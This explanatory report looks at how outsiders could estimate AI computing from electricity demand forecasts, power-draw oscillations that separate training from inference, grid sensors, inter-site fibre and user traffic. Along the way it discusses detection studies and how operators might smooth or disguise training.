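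Estimates for data centres alone differ by less than the queues might suggest. In July 2025 the Energy Department estimated that the country would need 100 GW of new peak capacity by 2030, including 50 GW for data centres, and Schneider Electric's scenarios for AI ranged from 16 to 65 GW (CIO Dive reports both). The department's figure for data centres is a little over half of the utilities' 90 GW.

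### The record of past forecasts

The best-known failure is still Huber and Mills' 1999 forecast that the internet economy would use half of American electricity within a decade. All data centres together use roughly 4.5% today. Berkeley Lab found that data centres' design loads were overstated, and two decades later new data centres in Texas showed the same pattern, drawing half of the power they had requested.

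American utilities have overestimated demand for long periods since then, although S&P Global Commodity Insights' *US National Power Demand Study* (2025) also finds some underestimates in recent years. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report* (2025) shows how fast expectations have moved. It adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators sent to federal regulators:

| Year of forecast | Growth in US summer peak over five years |
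|---|---:|
| 2022 | 24 GW |
| 2023 | 38 GW |
| 2024 | 64 GW |
| 2025 | 166 GW |

The 2022 forecast implied that peak demand would grow by about 0.6% a year, relative to a national peak of around 800 GW, and the 2025 forecast implied almost 4%. Electricity use is now growing by about 2% a year. Peak demand and annual use can grow at different rates, but utilities seem to have expected too little growth in 2022 and too much in 2025.

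The overestimate is already visible in Texas. In 2025, utilities forecast a peak of 109 GW for 2026, according to Vegas and colleagues. Demand in June 2026 reached 82.8 GW, a record for the month (ERCOT, 2026), and at the start of August the all-time record was still below 95 GW.

An earlier report that included officer letter projects had projected that Texas would be 6.2% short of power during the tightest hour of summer 2026. In July, ERCOT put the risk of an emergency at less than 1%. New generation helped, but much of the expected demand had also not arrived.

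The low forecasts of 2022 came after years of almost flat demand, and analysts can't predict a new kind of customer from a trend line. Such customers do show up in connection requests, so the requests are worth tracking despite the padding. The high forecasts came from treating the requests as demand. An analyst can guard against both errors by saving each year's list of requests and checking later which projects opened and how much power they drew. After a few years this gives a completion rate for each stage, though a rate based on small data centres and cryptocurrency mines may not hold for 1 GW AI campuses.

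## Inferring the type of work from changes in power draw

Short-term changes in a data centre's power draw can sometimes show whether its chips are training a model or answering users, which electricity totals do not. This is because a large training run makes thousands of chips work and pause together, while chips that answer users work largely independently. But the clearest training pattern repeats about once a second, and most of the meters whose data outsiders can see take readings far too rarely to record it.

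### Why training makes power swing

Training proceeds in short rounds, or iterations. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describe the cycle:

1. Each chip runs its share of the training data through the model.
2. It calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change.
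3. The chips exchange and combine these results, and none can continue until the exchange is complete.
4. Every chip updates its copy of the model and starts the next iteration.

A chip draws close to its rated power while it calculates and can fall close to idle power while it exchanges data with other chips. In readings from a large job on H100 racks, this swing mostly repeated 0.2 to 3 times per second. In the biggest jobs, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. Power also drops when the job saves its progress or recovers from a failure.

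The dips can be shallower. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models training power as a repeating cycle, with the busy phase taking up 55–80% of each cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses the same model with a drop of about 30% during the exchange, so a job drawing 100 MW would swing by about 30 MW.

Swings this large depend on the chips' power draw rising and falling together. If 10,000 servers each varied by 1 kW in step, their total would vary by 10 MW. If they varied independently, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically vary by only about 100 kW (1 kW times the square root of 10,000).

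### How inference differs

A chip answering a question first processes the prompt in a short burst of heavy calculation, then produces the answer piece by piece at lower power. Requests arrive at different times, and the software continually adds new ones to the batch and removes finished ones, so the bursts become hard to tell apart. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites cloud measurements in which training left only about 3% of rated power unused, because the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21%.

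An inference cluster should receive more requests, and so draw more power, at the times of day when most of its users are awake. No public power trace of a large inference cluster seems to show how strong this daily pattern is. It would be weaker for a service with users on every continent, and a company can flatten it by filling quiet hours with training or other jobs that nobody is waiting for.

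| Timescale | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 seconds | Brief peaks above the chips' rated power | Bursts as chips read prompts |
| 0.3 to 5 seconds | A regular swing with each iteration | Irregular changes that mostly cancel across servers |
| Minutes to hours | Occasional drops for saving, failures and restarts | Gradual changes in the number of requests |
| A day | Roughly flat | Probably higher when most users are awake |
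| Weeks to months | A step up when the run starts and down when it ends | Growth or decline with use of the service |

### Identifying the work from one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second, covering both training and inference for 17 language models, as well as 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. Just over half of the recordings were of training, so labelling every recording "training" would have scored about 55%.

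The most recognisable part of training was the parameter update, which depends more on memory speed than on calculation and causes a brief dip in power. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. For three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training. The fourth disguise updated only a small set of parameters and mixed these updates with ordinary inference. The classifier caught it 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule that checked for the dip.

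An inspector could instead record the permitted work and flag anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, an inspector would receive about 11,000 an hour and would need some way to combine the readings. An operator could defeat the method by secretly training while the inspector recorded the permitted work.

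Both tests used a single chip, so they do not show how well either method would work across different hardware or in a hall full of chips. Both methods also need a sensor at the chip, which an outsider would have only with the right to inspect.

### Detecting training at the site's meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested a more practical arrangement, a meter on the electricity supply of the whole site, using simulated data. In their simulated data centre, one main job accounts for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and several small training jobs share the rest. The detector has to tell whether the main job is training or inference. It works in four steps:

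1. Divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. For each piece, measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Find the path through the pieces that best follows a strong frequency, with a penalty for jumping from one frequency to another.
4. Report training if the path's score is higher than inference would normally produce.

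The detector has to follow a changing frequency because real iterations speed up and slow down, for example when a chip overheats and the others wait for it. It caught at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for one fixed frequency caught 98% when the frequency was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by about 0.4 cycles per second.

At that false-alarm rate, a site that never trained anything large would still trigger about three alarms a day, since a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combine the evidence over many hours. The most effective way for an operator to disguise training was to vary the amount of work in each iteration. This hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but 87% of the runs were still detectable from a full day of readings. In small-scale tests, training this way took 93% more computation to reach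 the same result.

These results are promising for a real meter, but the 96% figure depends on the simulation. The training half of the simulation draws on published measurements, while the researchers devised the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real power traces. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, false alarms will be more common.

### Why the meter has to be fast

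A meter that averages power over a time *t* shrinks a regular swing of frequency *f* to this fraction of its true size:

Fraction left = |sin(π*ft*) ÷ (π*ft*)|

For a swing that repeats about once a second:

| Averaging time | Share of the swing left |
|---|---:|
| 0.1 seconds | 98% |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% |
| 1 second | About 0% |
| 15 minutes | At most 0.04% |

A one-second average covers one full cycle, so the high and low phases cancel. A 100 MW swing would change a 15-minute average by at most 35 kW, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation at a large site. Hourly and monthly figures are even less useful.

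In the simulation, the detector needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, or one-second averages, it caught only about a third of the training runs. In a study that Gargiulo and Kulp describe, Rahman and Tajdari reached about 98% accuracy with one reading a second. But their readings came from software on the chips and included measures such as memory use, which a meter outside the building cannot record. The operator controls that software and could falsify the readings.

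### Who could see these patterns

The company running the jobs has by far the best information. It already knows what the jobs are, and Nvidia's chips can report their power draw every 1 to 100 milliseconds, according to Choukse and colleagues. A landlord or cloud provider may have detailed power readings without knowing what its customers are running.

Utilities usually compare a large customer's planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Some may soon have much more frequent readings. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports that NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has called on transmission owners to install disturbance recorders at computing sites. In July 2026 federal regulators ordered NERC to file standards for these sites by the end of the year.

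The recorders are meant to explain sudden losses of demand, but even that can be difficult. If a site's draw falls by 20%, a fifth of the equipment may have moved to backup power, or all of it may still be on the grid and doing less work. Alalem Albustami and colleagues show that these two cases can look identical at the grid connection once conditions settle. The site's own records would help, but owners do not yet have to share them.

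Sensors in homes can detect very large disturbances on the grid. On 22 July 2026, a power line fault in Northern Virginia made a group of data centres switch to backup power, removing about 3 GW of demand from the grid. Ting Labs, which has 1.4 million sensors in American homes, recorded the disturbance across the eastern half of the country. *The Role of High-Resolution Waveform Monitoring in Large-Load Disturbance Analysis* examines the same event with a monitor that takes 51,200 readings a second. These readings show that demand left the grid, but they don't show that any computing was lost, because backup power is meant to keep the computers running.

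A 100 MW training swing is a thirtieth the size of that event, though it repeats for weeks. Choukse and colleagues describe a faulty Florida power plant that caused oscillations of about 200 MW in 2019, and warn that training jobs could cause larger ones. Fast sensors might therefore detect a very large run from outside the data centre. A sensor on the data centre's local power line, or feeder, would get a stronger signal than one farther away, but it would also pick up the neighbours' equipment. None of the classification studies above tested a feeder sensor.

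### Power quality near American data centres

In 2024 Bloomberg used an earlier version of the same home sensor network, run by Whisker Labs, to study power quality near data centres. The analysis concerned harmonics, which are distortions in the shape of the electrical wave. American grid voltage should rise and fall smoothly 60 times a second. Some equipment adds smaller waves at multiples of that rate, such as 120 or 180 times a second. Total harmonic distortion compares their voltages, V₂, V₃ and so on, with the main wave, V₁:

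Total harmonic distortion = √(V₂² + V₃² + …) ÷ V₁

Sustained distortion of 8% or more can make motors and electronics run hot and wear out sooner. CleanTechnica's *Demand for Power at Data Centers is Disrupting Harmonics* (2024) gives the main results from February to October 2024:

- More than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of significant data centre activity.
- In the average county, about 1.7% of sensors had at least one monthly reading above 8%. The share was four times higher in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centres.
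- In neighbouring Prince William County, about 6% of 1,100 sensors exceeded 8%, nearly all of them within 7 miles of significant data centre activity.
- In York County, Virginia, more than 80 miles from the nearest major data centre activity, distortion averaged less than 3%.

The first result means little without knowing what share of all the homes with sensors were within 20 miles, because data centres and homes both cluster around large cities. The county comparisons are stronger evidence, but Loudoun and York differ in many ways besides data centres.

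The utilities disputed the readings. ComEd, which serves the Chicago area, said that sensors inside homes do not directly measure the grid, and that its own data, which it declined to share with Bloomberg, contradicted the readings. Dominion Energy said that 200 monitors on its Virginia network showed distortion within industry standards, and that most new data centres have their own substations, which limit their effect on neighbours.

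Household equipment can distort a reading, as ComEd says, but Bloomberg found high readings at several sensors in the same area, which are harder to attribute to equipment in individual homes. In Chicago, more than a third of the sensors had sustained high averages. CBS News later counted about 51,000 sensors in the area, so if the network was already near that size, more than 17,000 homes were affected. Whisker Labs also had a commercial interest in the issue, because it was about to start alerting customers to bad harmonics, according to Bloomberg's *Chicago Is Worst Area in the US for ‘Distorted’ Power Supplies* (2024).

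Both sets of measurements could be accurate, because they come from different places. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) explains that the usual industry limits apply where a customer connects to the shared grid, and that measured distortion varies by location. Uptime Institute's *Are data centers to blame for power quality issues?* (2025) adds that many data centres correct their own power quality, and that correlation alone does not prove they cause the problems. A better test would compare readings from nearby sensors before and after a data centre opens, using similar neighbourhoods farther away as a control.

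*Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It compares areas around data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the release of large AI models. It estimates 0.5 to 1 extra power outages a year near the data centres, and wholesale price increases of up to 25% in the worst-affected zone of the PJM grid. Tests with random dates and places make coincidence less likely, but a company may also expand its data centres around the time it releases a model, which could have the same effects.

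The study offers some evidence that data centres harm local power quality, but no way to detect training. It has verified training information for only four models and relies mainly on release dates, which come after training. It also uses known dates to look for effects on the grid, whereas an outsider tracking AI would have to infer the dates from those effects.

Harmonics are an even weaker clue to the type of work. They come from server power supplies, backup power systems and cooling motors, which ordinary data centres have too. They also occur at 120 cycles a second and above, while the power draw of training rises and falls roughly once a second. A high reading could at most suggest that a large electronic load is nearby.

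### What can hide or imitate training

Data centre owners have good reasons to smooth their power draw even if they have nothing to hide. NVIDIA notes that power plants can take from 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and repeated swings can damage generators. Choukse and colleagues tested three remedies:

- Software can give the chips extra calculations whenever their power falls. This slowed the main job by less than 5%.
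- A chip setting can stop power falling below a chosen level. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power, this used 10.5% more energy.
- Batteries or other storage in the racks can charge during the pauses and supply power during the calculations.

Operators already use some of these methods. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes smoothing software that runs all the time, and NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes energy storage built into newer racks. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* recommends software because the smoothing hardware in some racks lasts only one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues had expected such hardware to last reasonably long compared with a chip's typical five years.

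Smoothing doesn't always remove the pattern. The chip setting that Choukse and colleagues tested still allows power to vary by at least 20% of the chip's rating, from the 90% minimum to brief peaks of 110%. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, raising power during the pauses did not hide any runs. Storage is a bigger problem because a large enough system could flatten the site's draw. An inspector could place a meter between the storage and the chips, but an outsider could not.

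When tenants share a meter, readings from a fast meter may reveal one large training run among many smaller jobs, but they would not show which tenant is running it. In the simulation, the detector still caught every run when the main training job's share of the load fell to 20%.

Some training also looks like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the better ones. Producing the answers is inference, even though its purpose is training. If a company uses separate chips to produce the answers and to update the model, many of the chips may never perform a parameter update. Gargiulo and Kulp did not record reinforcement learning, and neither did Kimpson, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it.

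Other activity can also be mistaken for training. Inference on a large batch of stored questions can repeat in a regular cycle, as can some scientific programs. A chip's own power controls can oscillate too. Kimpson and colleagues measured such an oscillation on an Nvidia A100 at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, within the range they search for signs of training.

Daily patterns are just as ambiguous. Ordinary cloud services, like inference, have more users during the day, and cooling uses more electricity on hot afternoons. A site whose demand peaks at 3 p.m. could be running inference, hosting shopping websites or training a model in hot weather.

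### What each kind of meter could answer

Slow meters can still help track a single site. If demand rose by 100 MW within an hour and stayed there for two months before falling, 15-minute readings would clearly show both the rise and the fall. A large training run would fit that pattern, but so would a new tenant or a switch from the site's own turbines to grid power.

| Readings | Who normally has them | What they could answer |
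|---|---|---|
| Thousands or more per second, at each chip | The operator, or an inspector with access | Is this chip training, running inference or doing other work? |
| At least two per second, for the whole site | The owner, or a utility or inspector with a suitable meter | Is one large, synchronised training job probably running? |
| Every 5 to 15 minutes, for the whole site | The owner and the utility | When did demand change sharply, and does it follow a daily cycle? |
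| Hourly, for a region | The public | Did a very large load appear or disappear? |
| Monthly or yearly | The site's utility; the public sees mostly combined totals | How much electricity did customers use? |

An inspector would also want to know how much training took place, which a repeating swing in power draw does not show. Baker and colleagues propose re-running samples of an operator's declared jobs and using power meters to check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing. The power check requires a reliable estimate of how much power each job should draw, and they list producing one as an unsolved problem.

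## Reading data traffic between sites

A power meter covers one site, but companies now train some models across several buildings or cities at once. The chips in those places have to exchange data over fibre-optic cables. The volume of this traffic is a poor measure of AI computing, because the same amount of computing can need a great deal of traffic or almost none. The links themselves are better evidence, because they can show which data centres might work together on one model. If those data centres do work together, the largest possible training run is bigger than any single site could manage.

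Engineers measure network speeds in bits per second, and there are eight bits in a byte. A gigabit per second (Gbps) is a billion bits per second, a terabit per second (Tbps) is 1,000 Gbps, and a petabit per second (Pbps) is 1,000 Tbps.

### Three kinds of traffic

The largest flows stay inside a cluster. In Microsoft's Fairwater data centres, according to Converge Digest, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second (14.4 Tbps) with the others in its rack and 0.8 Tbps with chips in other racks. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that the network ports at a 300 MW site full of Nvidia's NVL72 racks would have a combined capacity of 44 Pbps. TeleGeography's *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (2025) puts all the international bandwidth in use worldwide at more than 6.4 Pbps, about a seventh of that capacity. Outsiders can't see the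 traffic inside a cluster, because it never leaves the site.

Companies mostly carry traffic between their data centres on fibre they own or lease, and they usually encrypt that traffic. TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks the world's cables, publishes totals but no figures for individual private links. Mauldin (2026), in *Connecting the AI Revolution*, reports that cloud, content and AI companies accounted for 75% of the international capacity in use in 2025, and that TeleGeography cannot separate AI from the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic are also building private networks between their most important data centres. International totals exclude domestic links, such as a cable between two American AI sites.

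Traffic between data centres and users is the most visible of the three, because it crosses the networks of internet providers. Some of it passes through internet exchanges, where networks exchange traffic, and some through companies such as Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for their owners and publishes statistics on its Cloudflare Radar site.

Cable licences and permits can add detail about the routes. A company needs a federal licence to land a submarine cable in the United States, and the application names the owners and landing points. On land, builders usually bury long-distance fibre beside major roads, which requires permits from the authorities along the route.

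| Traffic | Public evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a cluster | Equipment specifications, a few research papers | Mostly gives capacity, not use |
| Between data centres | TeleGeography totals, company announcements, cable licences, road permits | Almost no traffic figures for single links |
| Between data centres and users | Exchange statistics, Cloudflare Radar, surveys of internet providers | AI is a small part and hard to identify |

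### How much traffic training needs

The simplest way to train one model at several sites is data parallelism. Each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites then combine their changes to the parameters. The same kind of exchange within a single site makes its power draw swing.

If the sites pass the data around a ring, the average traffic is:

Traffic each way = parameters × bits per parameter × 2(*N* − 1)/*N* ÷ seconds between exchanges

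*N* is the number of sites. The factor 2(*N* − 1)/*N* equals 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it never reaches 2. For a model with 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes (16 bits) each, which two sites synchronise every 30 seconds:

10¹² × 16 bits ÷ 30 s ≈ 0.53 Tbps

If each training step takes 30 seconds and the sites synchronise only once every 100 steps, the interval becomes 3,000 seconds and the traffic falls to 5.3 Gbps.

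The number of chips does not appear in the formula and affects traffic only indirectly, by changing how often the sites exchange data. If a company doubled the chips at both sites and gave them twice as much data to process in each step, the computing would double but the traffic would stay the same. If the company instead used the extra chips to finish each step in half the time, the sites would exchange data twice as often and the traffic would double.

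| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Time between exchanges | Traffic each way, two sites |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 billion | 16 | 30 s | 53 Gbps |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 5 s | 3.2 Tbps |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 30 s | 533 Gbps |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 3,000 s | 5.3 Gbps |
| 1 trillion | 4 | 3,000 s | 1.3 Gbps |
| 10 trillion | 16 | 3,000 s | 53 Gbps |

An analyst who somehow measured 53 Gbps between two sites could not tell whether the model had 100 billion parameters or 10 trillion.

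A model's design adds to the uncertainty. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. The computing depends mainly on the parameters in use, while the traffic depends on all of them. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters but uses 288 billion at a time. A model that used all 2 trillion would produce the same traffic but need about seven times as much computing for each piece of text.

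Companies can also split a model by layers, with one site running the first part and passing its intermediate results to the next. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's training network, shows that this traffic grows with the amount of data processed. It would therefore track computing more closely, but an outsider would have to know that the company was using this method.

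### Training across several sites

Google has trained models across more than one site since the first Gemini. DCD reports that Google used multiple data centres for Gemini Ultra, the largest of the original models, but would not say how many. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes data-parallel training on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, also across multiple data centres. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing, and Google attributes the rest to recovering from failures, so the links between sites do not seem to have slowed the run much. Epoch AI describes the data centres as near one another.

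Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several. Li and colleagues report that 11.3% of the traffic in such multi-building jobs crosses between buildings. The links between buildings have only a third to an eighth of the capacity that the equipment inside could fill. Meta therefore uses data parallelism between buildings, which lets the chips keep calculating during most of the data exchange. Some of these buildings may be close enough together for Epoch AI to list them as one data centre.

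Training across longer distances is harder, but the signal delay is small. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, so a signal crosses 1,000 km in about 5 milliseconds. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres that far apart. Meta expects to need regions more than 200 km apart and has built a test network with spools of fibre up to 500 km long.

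Microsoft has publicly gone further than other companies in linking data centres. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* announces a dedicated network between its two Fairwater sites, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to MIT SMR Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*. Microsoft chose distant sites because no one place had enough land and power, and it plans to connect more sites. The announcement says the network makes joint training possible but does not name a model trained that way. It was published in November 2025, and the first Wisconsin building became operational only in April 2026, so the link existed months before the two sites could have shared a full-scale job.

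Epoch AI's study examines a much larger case, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would use spare capacity at an existing gas power plant, and 4,800 km of fibre would join them in a ring. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and train a model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days.
2. Training would take about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds.
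3. To slow training by no more than 5%, each exchange would have to finish in about 250 milliseconds.
4. A signal would need 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network.
5. At 16 bits per parameter, the model comes to 1.15 petabits, which a 6 Pbps link could carry in about 190 milliseconds.

The exchange would therefore take a little over 210 milliseconds, within the limit. The link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion for the data centres.

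This design is hypothetical, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses until they can't get enough power in one place. The study also shows why a link's capacity is a poor guide to its traffic. The sites would send an average of about 240 Tbps over a full 4.8-second step, or 4% of the link's capacity. Companies would pay for the unused capacity so that the chips did not have to wait.

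### Training over slower connections

A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by synchronising less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the difference between its current parameters and the last shared version. The system averages these differences and uses the result to update the shared model. Synchronising every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the total traffic 100-fold, but each synchronisation still sends its data in one large burst.

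Streaming DiLoCo removes the burst by dividing the model into fragments and sending them at different times. In the latest version, the sites also no longer have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that collects fragments from whichever groups of chips are ready, so if one group fails, the others can continue.

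The main Decoupled DiLoCo experiments split the model into 24 fragments and send one at each step. One simulation estimates the connection speed needed to keep the chips computing 95% of the time when a 5-billion-parameter model is trained across eight data centres with one-second steps. Ordinary data parallelism needs 198 Gbps, and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbps, about 236 times less. Sending one fragment at a time accounts for a factor of 24, and compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 gives another factor of 4, for 96 in total. Most of the rest comes from letting the data travel while the chips work on the next steps.

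The method also works on real long-distance connections. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions using 2 to 5 Gbps of bandwidth, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The conventional method was so slow because exchanging the whole model takes about 38 seconds at 5 Gbps. Douillard and colleagues call the comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large conventional run would arrange faster links first.

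Other developers have used even slower connections for larger models. 0G (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 GPUs with 1 Gbps links. Exchanging the full model at that speed would take almost half an hour, so the method depends on sending much less. More than 70 contributors trained another model, Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that training over the ordinary internet is growing about 20-fold a year, but thinks these projects are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

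There are limits to how far developers can cut the traffic. In Google's tests, 4-bit compression raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but 2-bit compression raised it by 32%. The comparisons with ordinary training cover models only up to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest ones. Li and colleagues at Meta consider only lossless methods, because losing information would make problems in training harder to trace. The largest training runs may therefore keep producing heavy traffic for some time, even though smaller runs can do without it.

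The important figure for an outsider is the 2 to 5 Gbps. Douillard notes that existing connections between data centres can often provide that much, so a company could train one model in several places without laying new fibre. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training among the trends that make limits on computing harder to enforce, since the chips no longer need to be in one large building.

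### What new fibre shows

A dedicated cable between two AI sites shows that they can exchange data quickly, and its capacity, if the owner reveals it, can suggest why they need to. Sending a copy of a 1-trillion-parameter model to another site once a day takes an average of 0.19 Gbps. A link of hundreds of terabits per second (Tbps) would be far larger than that requires, and plausible explanations would be joint training or moving stored data. Microsoft says its network will connect sites with exabytes of storage, and copying 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes) in a week would take 13 Tbps.

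Reported fibre lengths are less informative than they sound, because a fibre mile in the industry usually means one mile of one strand, and a cable contains many strands. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports "over 120,000 new fiber miles" in a year. Epoch AI's 6 Pbps link would need about 120 pairs, or 240 strands, so 120,000 fibre miles would cover a route of just 500 miles. Epoch AI's whole 23-site ring would need more than 700,000 fibre miles. Microsoft's new fibre may therefore be only a sixth of what the ring would need, although a reader who mistook the figure for route length would think the network was 40 times as long as the ring.

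A network described as "new" can also include older cables. In its other announcement, Microsoft says it built some of the cables for this network and had bought others years earlier. Someone watching for roadworks and permits would have missed the ones it bought. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that the United States has vast amounts of "dark fibre", which is unused cable already in the ground. A company can lease it and install equipment at each end, with little to see outdoors.

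The equipment at each end also determines how much a strand can carry. Epoch AI assumes 64 channels of 800 Gbps on each pair, or 51 Tbps. A pair using only one channel would carry less than 2% of that. A permit for a cable with 240 strands therefore gives an upper limit that could be many times the actual traffic for years.

New fibre between two sites is most useful as evidence of joint training when other evidence supports it. If a company announces a direct link between the sites, says that it is for training, and installs the same generation of chips at both, an analyst has good reason to consider their combined capacity when estimating the largest training run the company could attempt. Without the announcement, the cable could equally serve cloud customers or backups. Even if no new cable appears, joint training is still possible over existing ones.

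### Traffic from users

Answers from a language model take up very little room. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words averaging about 4 bytes. A quadrillion tokens a month comes to:

10¹⁵ × 4 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 2.63 million seconds ≈ 12 Gbps

Fortune (2026) reported that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from 480 trillion a year earlier. At 4 bytes per token, the 2026 volume averages 39 Gbps, about a twentieth of the capacity of one 800 Gbps channel.

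The text of all Google's tokens would be less than 0.002% of world internet traffic. *Internet Traffic Is Surging Worldwide* (Gaudiaut, 2026) gives United Nations figures of 7,300 exabytes on fixed networks and 1,500 on mobile networks in 2025, which together average about 2,230 Tbps.

Many of those tokens never reach a user. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort rather than real usage. But connections to AI services carry much more data than the text itself. Cisco's *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026) finds that a typical connection carries 338 kilobits a second. A model that produces a token every 9 milliseconds, Cisco's figure for one OpenAI model, generates 3.6 kilobits of text a second. The almost hundredfold difference probably comes from formatting, page elements, uploads and images. Even if every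 Google token needed 100 times its own size, the total would be 3.9 Tbps, or 0.17% of world traffic.

Images, video and agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks in many steps) add far more traffic than text does. The volumes in the last three rows below are round numbers chosen for comparison.

| Use | Volume | Average traffic | Share of 2025 world traffic |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Text | 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month | 39 Gbps | 0.002% |
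| Images | 1 billion a day, 1 MB each | 93 Gbps | 0.004% |
| Agent tasks | 1 billion a day, 26.8 MB each | 2.5 Tbps | 0.11% |
| Video | 1 billion minutes a day at 5 megabits a second | 3.5 Tbps | 0.16% |

The 26.8 MB comes from a single Cisco test of one agent, which researched a company using 44 web sources. Cisco describes this as 450% more traffic than if a person had done the task. Its diagram suggests an increase of roughly 350%, because 26.8 MB is about 4.5 times the 5.9 MB of web pages. An agent that runs in the same data centre as its model would send much less over public networks, since the data exchanged between them would stay within the data centre.

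Agents and long prompts also shift traffic towards uploads. Cisco found that 9% of connections to AI services uploaded more data than they downloaded, compared with about 0.5% for ordinary web traffic. That difference could help an internet provider recognise AI use, although encryption hides the content and increasingly makes the application hard to identify.

### What traffic growth shows

Providers' measurements show that AI is still a small part of internet traffic. Cisco calls it negligible beside video, and in *A connectivity milestone*, Arelion, which operates one of the largest internet backbones, reports "minimal AI traffic" so far. Their estimates of its growth rate vary much more. AppLogic Networks, which classifies traffic for internet providers, found growth of 90% on fixed networks and 80% on mobile ones. Cisco found a fourfold increase in eight months at two providers, equivalent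 to eightfold in a year.

AppLogic's figure is probably the better guide to overall demand, because it covers tens of millions of subscribers. Cisco's chart runs from about 20 million to 80 million bytes, which is tiny for an internet provider and suggests a small sample. Cisco also has a commercial interest in fast growth, because it sells network equipment. Both results still point to rising use, and neither requires information from the AI companies.

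Web statistics also differ in what they count. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Human Security that AI-driven activity nearly tripled in 2025, but much of that came from programs that collect web pages and prices. PPC Land reports that AI crawlers, which gather pages for AI companies, made up 4.2% of web traffic that year by Cloudflare's measure. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that automated programs of all kinds made 35.5% of web requests, up from 30.1% a year earlier. These shares can't be converted into data volumes, because a request can be for a few bytes or a whole film. They are an even poorer guide to the amount of computing, because downloading a page takes almost none.

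General traffic totals are even less useful. Cloudflare reports that internet traffic grew by 19% in 2025, but its index excludes bots, and so probably many AI agents. Exchange operators can measure all the traffic that passes through their equipment, but they don't know what most of it is for. DE-CIX, a large operator, attributes its growth to streaming, AI, connected devices and remote work, and its peak traffic reflected major live events, according to TelcoNews. If AI were 1% of a network's traffic and grew by 90% while everything else stayed the same, the total would rise by 0.9%, which the extra traffic from a popular football match could hide.

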